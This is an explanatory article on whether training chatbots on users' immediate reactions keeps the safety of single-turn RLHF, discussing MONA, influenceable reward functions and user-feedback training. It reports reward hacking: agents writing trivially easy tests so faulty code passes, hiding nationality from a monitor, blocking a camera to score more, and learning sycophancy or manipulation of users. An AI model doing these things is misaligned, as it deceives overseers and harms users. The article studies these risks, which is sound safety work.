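# Training chatbots on the user's immediate reaction: does it keep the safety of single-turn RLHF?

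## What is the difference between a rater's score and a user's reaction?

Chatbot developers start with a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Such a model writes fluently, but its answers can be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe, so developers train it further on human judgements of its replies. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In the classic version, hired raters score single replies to prompts written mostly by other people. Developers have since become interested in a cheaper source of judgement, users' own reactions during ordinary use, such as pressing thumbs-up, complaining or saying thanks.

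A reply can be rewarded after a single step whether the reward comes from a rater's score or a user's reaction. But a user reacts after reading the reply, which is usually about their own problem and may have changed their mood or beliefs. It is an open question in AI safety whether training on users' reactions is a small, manageable change to RLHF or rewards a model for influencing the people it talks to.

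### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. A team of about 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt x and a reply y and predicts how much people would like the reply, expressed as a number R(x, y). In the last step, which involved no humans, the chatbot answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more probable. Researchers call the chatbot's rule for replying its policy, written as the probability π(y | x) of each reply given the prompt, and they call the adjustment a policy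 update.

A ranking has no units, so the reward model needs some rule that connects numbers to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain. The probability that a person prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If two replies have equal scores, the person is equally likely to pick either one. If one leads by 2 points, the person picks it about 88 per cent of the time. Training selects the function R that makes the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 10 to every reply's score changes none of them. A learned R has errors, and a policy optimized too strongly against it will exploit them, so developers usually also subtract a penalty for moving far from the model they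 started with.

InstructGPT's training environment presented one prompt, took one reply, returned one reward and ended the episode. A problem of this shape is a contextual bandit, after the one-armed bandit of the casino: a gambler sees some context, pulls one lever and collects one payoff. The prompt is the context and the reply is the lever. Leaving aside the penalty, the objective is to choose the policy π that maximizes

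E[R(x, y)], with x drawn from a fixed distribution of prompts and y from π(· | x).

General reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards over many steps, and each action affects the situation in which the next is taken. In a bandit problem, by contrast, "the completion does not define the next prompt", as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it. Bandit RLHF is any RLHF with one prompt, one reply, one score and no credit from later turns. The prompt may itself contain a long conversation. A reply at the tenth turn is still a bandit action as long as its score covers that reply alone and it gets no credit for the scores of later replies. A bandit-trained model therefore gains nothing by steering a conversation towards easier praise later.

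### What changes when the user supplies the score

Now put the user in the rater's place. After reading y the user is in some state of mind θ, which takes in their mood, their beliefs and their trust in the chatbot. They then do something, u′: press a button, type a message, leave. A function g turns u′ into a number, and the objective becomes

E[g(u′)], where u′ depends on x, y and θ, and θ in turn depends on x, y and what the user was like before.

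This is a one-turn reaction reward: a reward computed from the user's first response to a reply and credited to that reply only.

Training on the user's reaction is still formally a bandit problem. The expected value of g(u′), averaged over everything the user might feel and do, is a function of the prompt and reply, so a developer could label it R(x, y) and use the same algorithm. But the reply now affects the score both through the user's opinion of it and through its effect on the user. A smooth reply can mislead a hired rater too, but it isn't about the rater's own plan, health or marriage, so it presumably has less effect on them.

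A user might present a weak business plan and ask for an opinion. To use invented numbers, a candid reply that lists the flaws might deserve a 3 on merit, and a flattering reply a 1. If flattery also improves the user's mood, and that adds 5 to the score they give, the flattering reply gets a 6 and the candid one still gets a 3. The order flips because the mood effect is larger than the 2-point gap in merit. If the effect were only 1 point, the candid reply would still score higher.

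### Turning a reaction into a number

Developers can choose from many user reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, list thumbs up and down, whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. The last arrives too late to count as a one-turn reaction. Developers of a writing or coding assistant can also track whether the user keeps an edit it proposed. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried several definitions of a good reply based on the user's next message: the user answered at all, the answer had at least 5 or 20 words, or a classifier detected joy in an answer of at least five words. They call these coarse proxies and note that a long answer may be a tirade.

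Users usually give no clear verdict on a reply. On Meta's chatbot, about 0.1 per cent of the model's messages receive a heart emoji, the signal that Han and colleagues chose to train on. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classifies the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, and reports praise or satisfaction in 1.25 per cent of them. In another 26.51 per cent, users tried the same request again and included some feedback. The function g therefore has to assign a value to silence and changes of subject as well as to praise. Han and colleagues score every reply without a heart as 0.

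*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that remembers users' preferences and turns their reactions into rewards. A program scans the user's next message for keywords. Negative ones such as "incorrect" or "redo" contribute −1, and positive ones such as "thanks" or "continue" contribute up to +1. The program also measures how similar the new message is to the previous one, on a scale where 1 means the closest match in meaning. If the similarity is below 0.2, it assumes that the user has changed the subject and shrinks the reward, because the message is then weak evidence about the quality of the last reply. Finally, it clips the result to the range from −1 to +1.

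That number adjusts a short list of numbers kept for each user, while the chatbot's own parameters stay frozen. The list helps decide which stored notes about the user's preferences go into the next prompt. A bad reaction may have nothing to do with those notes, so the program subtracts the user's average reward and then multiplies the result by a weight for how much the choice of notes probably contributed. Suppose the average is 0 and the user writes that an answer is incorrect, which gives a reward of −1. If none of the retrieved notes resembled the question, the weight is 0.9 and the update uses −0.9. If a relevant note was retrieved, the chatbot more likely caused the error, so the weight is 0.2 and the update uses −0.2.

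The signal is crude but carries some information. The system solved 55.2 per cent of its test tasks with the per-user adjustment, while the same pipeline without it solved 52.0 per cent. The signal is also somewhat fragile. When Hao and colleagues replayed their logs with half of the negative keywords deleted, the learned user profiles did not change, but when they added noisy negative keywords, the profiles doubled in size and pointed in a largely different direction. The experiment provides little evidence for or against influence, because the users were simulated and the reward could only change which notes the chatbot saw. But the scoring rule does not take the answer into account, so a "thanks" earns the same reward whether the answer was a correct proof or a pleasant mistake.

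A language model can replace the keyword list. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a model reads the conversation and labels the user's last utterance as positive, neutral or negative feedback. Its prompt counts simply moving on to the next stage as positive. Interpreting feedback better does not guarantee better training, however. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether using the content of users' feedback improves training more than using only whether it was positive or negative. They found that it helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

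### Design choices that often travel together

A team that moves from hired raters to user reactions tends to change several things at once, so it can easily credit or blame the wrong change for the results.

The most visible difference is who judges. InstructGPT's contractors mostly ranked replies to other people's prompts, and OpenAI's paper concedes that they could misread what a prompt's author wanted. Han and colleagues' main argument for switching to user feedback is that annotators who follow written guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. There are also commercial reasons to switch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that user feedback costs the provider nothing and that satisfied users are good for business.

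The same person may judge a reply before or after it has had its effect, so when the judging happens is separate from who does it. A user who picks between two pieces of advice is in a different position from a user who rates one piece after following it. In one setting that Williams and colleagues simulate, the user asks whether to try something harmful, decides, and later gives feedback that depends on how the experience felt.

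The model may also have more or less information about its judge. A customer's prompt contains nothing about the contractor who will rank the replies, whereas a user's own conversation contains many clues about the person who will react. Jin and colleagues summarize each user's past conversations in a persona, a short description of what the user likes. They give it both to the chatbot, which writes 64 candidate replies, and to the reward model that ranks them. The aim is to personalize replies, for example by including more statistics for a user who likes them. The persona would presumably also help a model find the kind of flattery that works on that user. Yet the score in this method comes from a reward model rather than a live reaction, so a model can have detailed information about its judge without being rewarded for the user's immediate reaction.

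User reactions can reach the policy update directly or through a reward model. Williams and colleagues train directly on thumbs up and down, using an algorithm that accepts unpaired good and bad examples. Han and colleagues first train a reward model, P[Love], on a million examples to predict whether a reply will get a heart. An outside rater is a person or model that scores a reply without being a party to the conversation. P[Love] takes no part in the conversation either, but it differs from an outside rater because it has learned to predict what people did after a reply had affected them. In the business-plan example, an accurate model of this kind would return 3 and 6, which include the effect of mood.

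A user's reaction can train a chatbot without being converted into a score. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) show the chatbot the user's follow-up message and recompute how probable each word of its original reply would have been if it had seen that message first. Training then discourages the words that have become less probable and encourages the others. If a user asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains, the extra words lose probability. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under idealized assumptions this method maximizes the user's own hidden reward, so the training signal can still reflect the user's state of mind without an explicit score.

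The last choice is how many turns the reward covers. A one-turn reaction reward counts only the user's first response, but a developer could instead reward the length of the whole conversation. Pang and colleagues tried to predict the number of future user turns from a single reply and could not train an effective scorer. Conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiments last one turn in some settings and two in others, and the one-turn settings more closely match the reward defined here.

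*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes feedback that falls between a rater's score and a user's reaction. To train this early Anthropic assistant, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, asking for help with any text-based task they liked. At each of the model's turns, they chose the more helpful and honest of two replies and continued from there, making about four comparisons per conversation. A reward model trained on these choices then supplied the score for reinforcement learning. The workers took part in the conversation as users do, so earlier replies could influence their judgment, but they were paid to judge and read both replies before choosing.

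Reading both replies could matter a good deal, because if flattery in one merely puts the worker in a generous mood, that mood should raise both scores. The business-plan scores would become 8 for the candid reply and 6 for the flattering one, but the candid reply would still lead by 2, so a reward model that learns only from differences would be unaffected. Comparing replies would not correct for flattery that makes only its own reply look better, or for factual errors. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

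## How much of the safety of bandit RLHF carries over?

In bandit RLHF, a model gains no reward by setting up easier praise later in the conversation. This safety property does not depend on good raters. A one-turn reaction reward keeps it, which is the main reason to consider such a reward a small step away from standard practice.

### What short-sighted training prevents

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) divide it by the number of steps it takes. Single-step reward hacking is one undesired action with a high reward, such as a reply that agrees with a user's mistaken belief. Multi-step reward hacking is an undesired strategy with a high total reward, in which at least two of the steps are needed together because none of them is enough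 alone.

Multi-step hacks are more worrying because there are far more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and an early action can spoil the evaluation of a later one. Reinforcement learning can also discover strategies that experts do not understand. The Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder, and people saw how good it was only after the game. Go has an exact scoring rule, so a baffling move that wins is good. But when a baffling strategy pleases human judges, they may have no way to tell whether it is brilliant or exploits a flaw in their judgement.

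Two formulas capture the difference between ordinary and short-sighted training. Suppose an agent in situation sᵢ chooses action aᵢ. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σⱼ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ)], summed over all later steps j = i + 1, …, T,

where r is the reward, T is the last step and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that shrinks distant rewards. Myopic training drops the sum and maximizes r(sᵢ, aᵢ) alone. The optimization horizon, which is the number of steps whose rewards count towards the choice of the current action, is then one.

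For example, suppose a user asks a chatbot about a headache (the numbers are again invented). A plain answer gets a reward of 3, and the chatbot's next reply gets 4. A vague hint at something serious gets only 2, but the next reply gets 9 because it reassures a user who is now frightened. Ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting adds the two rewards, so it reinforces the hint, which totals 11 against 7. Myopic training reinforces the plain answer instead, because it compares only the immediate rewards of 3 and 2.

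A short horizon has an obvious cost, since the agent has no reason to do preparatory work that pays off only later. Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), makes up for this with a second term. The agent maximizes

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer in advance.

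Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper makes the safety claim precise. It uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects among the agent's action, the states of the world and the rewards. An agent has a control incentive over a state if it could score higher by controlling that state. With a single decision, this happens exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action, through the state, to a reward that counts in training. According to the theorem, an ordinary agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from the current step to the last one, while a MONA agent has a control incentive only over the state its action immediately produces and over that step's reward and approval.

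The proof starts from the fact that an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the end. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each of those states leads to a reward that counts, so the agent can gain reward by controlling any of them. Under MONA, the action still affects later states, but later rewards do not count towards the choice of that action or affect anything that does, so the agent gains nothing by controlling those states.

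The theorem is about incentives, and Farquhar and colleagues say that it does not guarantee good behaviour. A myopic agent may find a multi-step hack by accident if each step is rewarded immediately. A model might also pursue hacks because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training. And the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's present judgement, for example by making a bad action look as though it will turn out well.

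### How much difference the horizon makes

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on programming problems. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash read a problem in plain language, wrote ten test cases for it and then wrote a program. A separate, frozen copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but, by design, not for how well they covered the problem. The program's score then depended on the share of those tests it passed. So the agent could cheat by writing tests that were correct but far too easy, which raised its reward only at the second step, when a poor program passed them.

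The researchers ran both methods with ten random seeds each and the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether the program's score also counted towards the choice of tests. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer. They did this because Gemini was already so good at such problems that training would have had little to improve.

Ordinary reinforcement learning earned more measured reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back, and MONA's did better. The transcripts show that the ordinary agent wrote tests its faulty programs could pass. After about 500 training steps, when asked for a program that sorts numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called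 Python's sorting function. In a simulated loan office, ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that slipped applicants' nationality past a monitor, while MONA did not.

The team varied the horizon in a small grid game called Camera Dropbox. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the game ends when a camera detects a box going in. But the agent can first block the camera with one box and then score with both. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent did what the designers wanted. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. In a variant where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent started cheating only at longer horizons than in the original game.

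The team also started some training runs with an agent that always cheated, and MONA trained it to stop. An agent might avoid a hack only because it never happens to try it, but this one was already using the hack, so the change in incentives must have made it stop.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the size of the effect from the team's released data. Agents trained in the ordinary way cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and did the intended task 7.7 per cent of the time. For MONA the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent. But the approval in these runs was calculated from the ideal behaviour, which no real overseer knows. When Heath used approval from trained classifiers instead, the best run still showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. This suggests that training with short horizons preserves performance only when the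 approval is good. However, Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that fails at nearly everything gets few chances to cheat.

Farquhar and colleagues designed all these settings to bring out multi-step hacking, so the rates do not predict how often a chatbot would learn it. But the results show that the horizon can determine the outcome when the rewards are the same.

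### What survives when the user is the judge

MONA's designers consider the method close to ordinary chatbot RLHF. They think rating single replies already avoids multi-step reward hacking and is safer than reinforcement learning on the result of a whole task. Unlike RLHF, MONA can also allow limited optimization against a reward from the environment.

The argument about later turns still holds when the user supplies the score, because the proof of Theorem 3.1 depends on which rewards count, not on who gives them. A reply affects the user's state of mind, which affects the next message and perhaps every message after it, but only the next message counts towards that reply's reward. If the 2s and 3s in the headache example were a user's ratings instead of a contractor's, myopic training would still choose the plain answer, because the higher rating from scaring the user would come one turn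 too late to count.

For the same reason, a one-turn reward gives a model little incentive to keep people talking. Suppose a developer awards 1 point for every further message from the user. A reply that leads to 20 more messages earns 20 points if the whole conversation counts. If only the user's first response counts, it earns 1 point, the same as a reply that prompts one quick question. The model might well learn to end its replies with a question, because that helps to get the next message, but it would get no reward for making someone dependent on it over several weeks.

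Any hack that training rewards must also fit into a single reply, where a developer has a fair chance of finding it. The developer can pull out the highest-scoring replies and read each one next to the prompt and the reaction. Farquhar and colleagues argue on pragmatic grounds that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent, but they add that designers have to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

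A chatbot's answer of a few paragraphs probably meets that condition. A coding agent's turn may not, because the agent can edit files and run programs for an hour before the user responds. If all of those actions share the reward from the user's reaction, a one-turn reward covers a long plan. The agent could weaken a test early in the turn and benefit from it later in the same turn, much as in the programming experiment. So the protection depends on how much a model does between two messages from the user.

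Reading replies one at a time could also miss risks that build up over a conversation in which each reply seems acceptable. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of a user who keeps discussing a conflict with someone. Agreeable replies encourage the user to come back and share more sensitive details, which an assistant could then exploit to steer the user. The paper presents this as a possible mechanism to test. One-step credit would not reward the assistant for planning such a sequence, but it could still produce one by accident if each agreeable reply got a good reaction of its own.

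Developers can also unintentionally let one turn get credit for feedback on another. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' next messages in WildChat's ChatGPT conversations. Because praise is rare, they also counted a user's neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a message with positive feedback within two turns of it. This added about 12,300 positive examples, an increase of 29 per cent. It is a reasonable guess about quality, but it lets a reply get credit for a thank-you that arrives a turn or two later. The effect is presumably small with a two-turn window, and larger for a reward model that predicts whether users return next week, even if that model scores one reply at a time.

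In live training, unlike RLHF on a fixed set of prompts, the model's replies affect which conversations people start later, and the model is then trained on those conversations. A one-turn reward does not credit a reply for this effect, so training still does not directly reinforce bringing about prompts that are easier to score well on. But the mix of prompts can drift, and developers would have to watch for that.

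None of this stops sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve it, because a sycophantic reply gets its reward in one step. They suggest combining MONA with methods that improve the judging itself. Bandit RLHF with hired raters does not solve sycophancy either, since raters can also prefer replies that match their own beliefs. Switching to user reactions may well make the problem worse.

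User reactions also differ from the approval that MONA calls for. Farquhar and colleagues want approval to depend on how good an action looks in advance, and multi-step hacking returned when they based it on how the rest of the task turned out. A user's reaction depends on an outcome too, but only the first one.

### What users know that raters do not

Another argument for user reactions, besides the short horizon, is that they may be better evidence than raters' judgments. Users know what they meant by a prompt and can sometimes see whether the answer worked. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of a user who runs the chatbot's code and reports an error. A rater would have to run the same code, perhaps on the same machine, to learn as much.

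This advantage is largest where the user can check the result before responding. Someone who asks how to repair a friendship will usually react before trying the advice, so a one-turn reward reflects how the advice sounded. Waiting for the result would give better evidence about the advice, but it would weaken the theoretical safety of a short horizon by giving the reply more time to affect the user.

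The most direct comparison of user reactions with raters' judgments comes from Peng and colleagues, who tested their reward model against eight conventional ones on picking the best of several replies. On a hard test where style and length can mislead the judge, their larger model chose correctly 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 62.8 per cent for the best conventional model. They think this is because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. On RewardBench, a widely used general test, their model scored 86.0 per cent and the best conventional model 95.1 per cent. User reactions seem to be a better guide than raters in some respects and a worse one in others.

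Having more users also helps. Peng and colleagues got better reward models from the same amount of data when it came from ten times as many people. Jin and colleagues found that a chatbot trained on conversations from 1,268 users was better than one trained on a similar amount of data from ten users. A few dozen hired contractors cannot easily match that variety.

Besides the persona-based scoring already described, Jin and colleagues' Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI) includes a method that uses complaints. When a user asks for a change, the model rewrites its earlier reply accordingly, and training then makes the rewrite more probable and the original less so. The model is instructed to follow safety and ethical guidelines in the rewrite even if the user suggests otherwise, and a reward model discards rewrites that score lower than the original. Only requests for change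 produce training examples, so a "thank you" does not reinforce a reply. However, a reply that satisfies the user when it shouldn't also goes uncorrected.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and compared its replies with ChatGPT's original ones. OpenAI's o3 model judged each comparison by trying to predict which reply the user would prefer. The untrained model won 32.5 per cent of the comparisons. It won 46.3 per cent after training on rewrites made without the user's follow-up message, and 52.0 per cent after training on rewrites made with it. The follow-up messages helped, but most of the gain came from the rest of the procedure. In a separate test, ten people compared replies from the untrained model and the model trained on user-guided rewrites, and they preferred the trained model's replies 72.6 per cent of the time.

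RLHI also raised the average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. For this experiment, Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed to the first wrong step in a mathematical solution without correcting it. Human annotators had already identified those steps, so the feedback was more reliable than an ordinary user's would be. The result suggests that a model can learn a lot from feedback that locates its mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about how often users can locate them.

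Jin and colleagues used a fixed set of old conversations between users and ChatGPT. They kept the users' messages and had Llama write new chatbot replies around them. The users never saw the model in training, so its replies could not have improved their mood or changed their minds. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reactions contain useful information, but it could not have detected a model learning to influence people. Such influence would become possible in a system that keeps learning from its own users, from which Jin and colleagues expect large gains.

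Raw reactions also need a lot of cleaning. Without quality filtering, rewrites improved scores on standard benchmarks by 3.3 points rather than 17.7. Peng and colleagues found that users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. They used another language model to find such complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3 per cent of their 186,000 examples. Without this correction, their smaller reward model learned to favour answering even when it should have favoured a refusal. Its accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless question rose from 72.0 to 97.0 per cent.

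This episode supports the optimistic case in one way, because the fault lay in single replies and the researchers could find and fix it by reading them. But they needed a judge outside the conversation, because the problem in these cases was what the users themselves wanted.

Missing feedback is harder to correct for. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats an action such as copying a reply as depending on both whether the user liked the reply and whether the user was inclined to give feedback at all. Suppose 60 out of 100 people like a piece of code and 60 out of 100 like a piece of advice. If half of the satisfied programmers copy the code and a tenth of the satisfied advice-seekers copy the advice, the developer sees 30 copies of the code and 6 of the advice. A reward model trained on those counts would rate the code as five times as popular, even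 if the users knew their own needs perfectly well.

Research in 2026 has moved towards learning from follow-up messages with less human preparation. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method compares a reply's probability with and without the user's next message. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback, and its win rate on the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent. With randomly chosen conversations, it rose to 50.7 per cent, and results on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly. As in Jin and colleagues' work, the users in these logs had been talking to models other than the one being trained.

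The same method adapts quickly to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual replies, the trained model beat its starting version more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 exchanges. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to them. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-ups may reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking replies, and that a user could steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour over time. Their method cannot by itself tell well-meant feedback from hostile feedback, although they suggest that the prompt used to interpret feedback could include principles for the model to follow.

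*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model while it is in use. The system sends each conversation with OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, to a server that updates the model in the background. A judge model reads a reply together with the user's next message and votes several times on whether the reply was good, bad or neither, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the message contains a real correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns it into a hint, and training moves the model towards what it would have written with that hint. The model matched individual users' preferences after about ten sessions. But Wang and colleagues simulated those users, so no reply could change a real person's mood or beliefs.

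## Can a one-turn reward still favour influencing the user?

A one-turn reward gives a model no incentive to plan ahead, but it comes from someone who has just read the reply. If the reply changed what that person wants or believes, the reward reflects their standards after reading it, which may differ from the ones they had when they asked. Standard RLHF theory cannot represent this difference because it assumes each person has one fixed reward function.

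### The earlier self and the later self

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds θ, the person's state of mind, which here includes their preferences. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. An action aₜ can change the world and the person together, with probability

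T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

A person can then value the same event differently before and after they change, and whoever designs the training has to choose which valuation to use.

To say that a system influenced someone, one needs a comparison. Carroll and colleagues compare the person with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. A policy π influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | doing nothing),

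and an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximizes it influences the person in this sense. The definition is broad. It covers accidental side effects as well as steering that pays, so it goes further than the control incentives in MONA's theorem. It also covers good effects, such as teaching someone algebra.

In the paper's main example, a system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Bob values being shown the theories at −100 in his natural state and at +100 as a conspiracy theorist. If the system adds up Bob's ratings over time, each from the state he was in just before the action, two rounds of influence total −100 + 100 = 0 and three total +100. Assuming doing nothing is worth 0 to the natural Bob, influence therefore scores higher than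 doing nothing once the horizon reaches three steps.

When the horizon is cut to one step, the first act of influence scores −100 if the judge is Bob before he has seen the material, so training discourages it. If the judge is Bob just after he has seen it, the same act scores +100 and training reinforces it. A short horizon therefore protects Bob only if his earlier self is the judge.

A user can press thumbs-up only after reading the reply, and by then θₜ has become θₜ₊₁, so the reaction seems to come from the later self. This is an inference from Carroll and colleagues' definitions, not a result in their paper. They instead put a chatbot whose user rates every turn under "real-time reward", in which the person's current state evaluates each action. That is reasonable if one reply barely changes the user. When the paper discusses training on single replies, it allows the feedback to come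 from either state, depending on how one models it.

A single reply rarely converts anyone, so a realistic version of Bob's case is milder. In another of the paper's examples, which is closer to this, both the natural and the influenced self prefer being left alone by 5 points. The natural self gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, while the influenced self is more generous and gives 25 and 20. Carroll and colleagues use the example against adding up ratings over many steps, but it also applies to a single reaction. If the person gives the rating after the reply has affected them, influencing them gets a rating of 20 and leaving them alone gets 5, so training reinforces influence even though neither self prefers it. Flattery that puts the user in a generous mood works the same way.

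However, the later self can be the right judge. Carroll and colleagues give an example with the same structure as Bob's case, in which a personal trainer nudges a tired client who doesn't want to be nudged but welcomes it once he or she has become more energetic. Many people would approve of that influence. Always deferring to the earlier self can also do harm. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns even though he would have come to question them. A reward based on the user's immediate reaction can be just as high for manipulating people as for teaching them something.

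### Why RLHF fits two descriptions

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and list ordinary RLHF for chatbots under two of them. One is "final reward", in which the person as they are at the end evaluates everything that came before. The other is "myopic reward", which counts only the current step.

The labels "final" and "myopic" both fit because they rest on different choices of time step. If each word fragment is a step, a reply is a long sequence during which the rater's opinion can shift, and "final" refers to the rater at the end, who judges the whole sequence with the opinion they hold by then. If each conversational turn is a step, the same training is "myopic" because it scores one action and ignores everything after it.

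Hired raters also judge replies after reading them, when the replies may already have influenced them, so RLHF can reward a model for winning them over with flattery, an authoritative tone or omissions. Carroll and colleagues suggest understanding sycophancy this way. To describe ordinary RLHF as final reward, they have to assume that each rater starts every reply in the same state of mind. This is probably fairly close to true of contractors who rate replies to strangers' prompts, but a user starts each turn in the state of mind the previous reply left them in.

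### Would a longer horizon help?

Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons reduce influence or cause it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two positions by separating three effects of the horizon.

A short horizon keeps a model from learning some kinds of influence. If it takes five turns to talk someone into a belief, and the first four earn no reward by themselves, a model trained on one-turn rewards can learn the strategy only by luck.

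A short horizon can also keep influence from increasing the total reward, even where influence is possible, as in Bob's case when his earlier self does the rating. The paper proves a general version for a person with two possible states and an irreversible switch between them. Suppose the system can get more reward per step on average after the switch than it ever could without it, by at least some fixed margin. Then the switch maximises the sum of real-time ratings for every sufficiently long horizon, because the system loses reward only once to bring about the switch, while the advantage keeps growing. For example, if the system loses 200 points to bring about the switch and then gains 2 points per step, it breaks even after 100 steps.

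The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a short horizon can hide the long-term downsides of influence. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a better immediate response than real news but leaves the user disillusioned, and everything the system recommends afterwards scores lower. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait for any user who still trusts it, while one that plans two or more steps ahead and replans as it goes chooses the news. YouTube explored longer horizons in its recommendations partly to avoid clickbait.

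A developer cannot rely on a longer horizon to solve the problem, because a horizon long enough to remove the incentive for clickbait might also be long enough to reward addiction. The incentive to influence the user also doesn't always change in one direction as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which a particular kind of influence is impossible with a horizon of 1, not worthwhile with horizons of 2 to 5, worthwhile from 6 to 15, and no longer worthwhile at 16.

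Chatbot flattery that users eventually see through would work like clickbait. A reward based on an immediate thumbs-up favours it, while one based on whether users still trust the chatbot a month later would penalise it. But a month-long reward would also give the model an incentive to make users dependent. One-turn training avoids that risk but ignores any harm that takes longer than a turn to appear.

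### A reaction is an observed consequence

Farquhar and colleagues require the overseer in MONA to approve actions based on how they look in advance. The overseer may predict an action's consequences, even by using a prediction market or a research project, but may not wait to observe them. A user's reaction does not meet this condition because it is a consequence of the action.

A hired rater who reads a reply and scores it more or less meets this condition, because the reply has not yet done anything to the person who asked. A reaction records what it did. The causes run

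reply → user's new state of mind → reaction → reward.

By the reasoning behind MONA's theorem, rewarding the user's reaction therefore adds a control incentive over the user's next state but not over any later state. The optimistic argument about the horizon fails for the first turn, though it holds from the second onwards. The reward depends on the user's state only until they press a button, but the change in the user may last much longer, and training neither encourages nor discourages this.

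Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how strongly they depend on outcomes. Near the safe end, the overseer predicts how useful an action will be without seeing what the agent does next. At the other end, the overseer plays the whole task out in the real world and computes the approval from the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. A user's reaction to one turn would fall between these.

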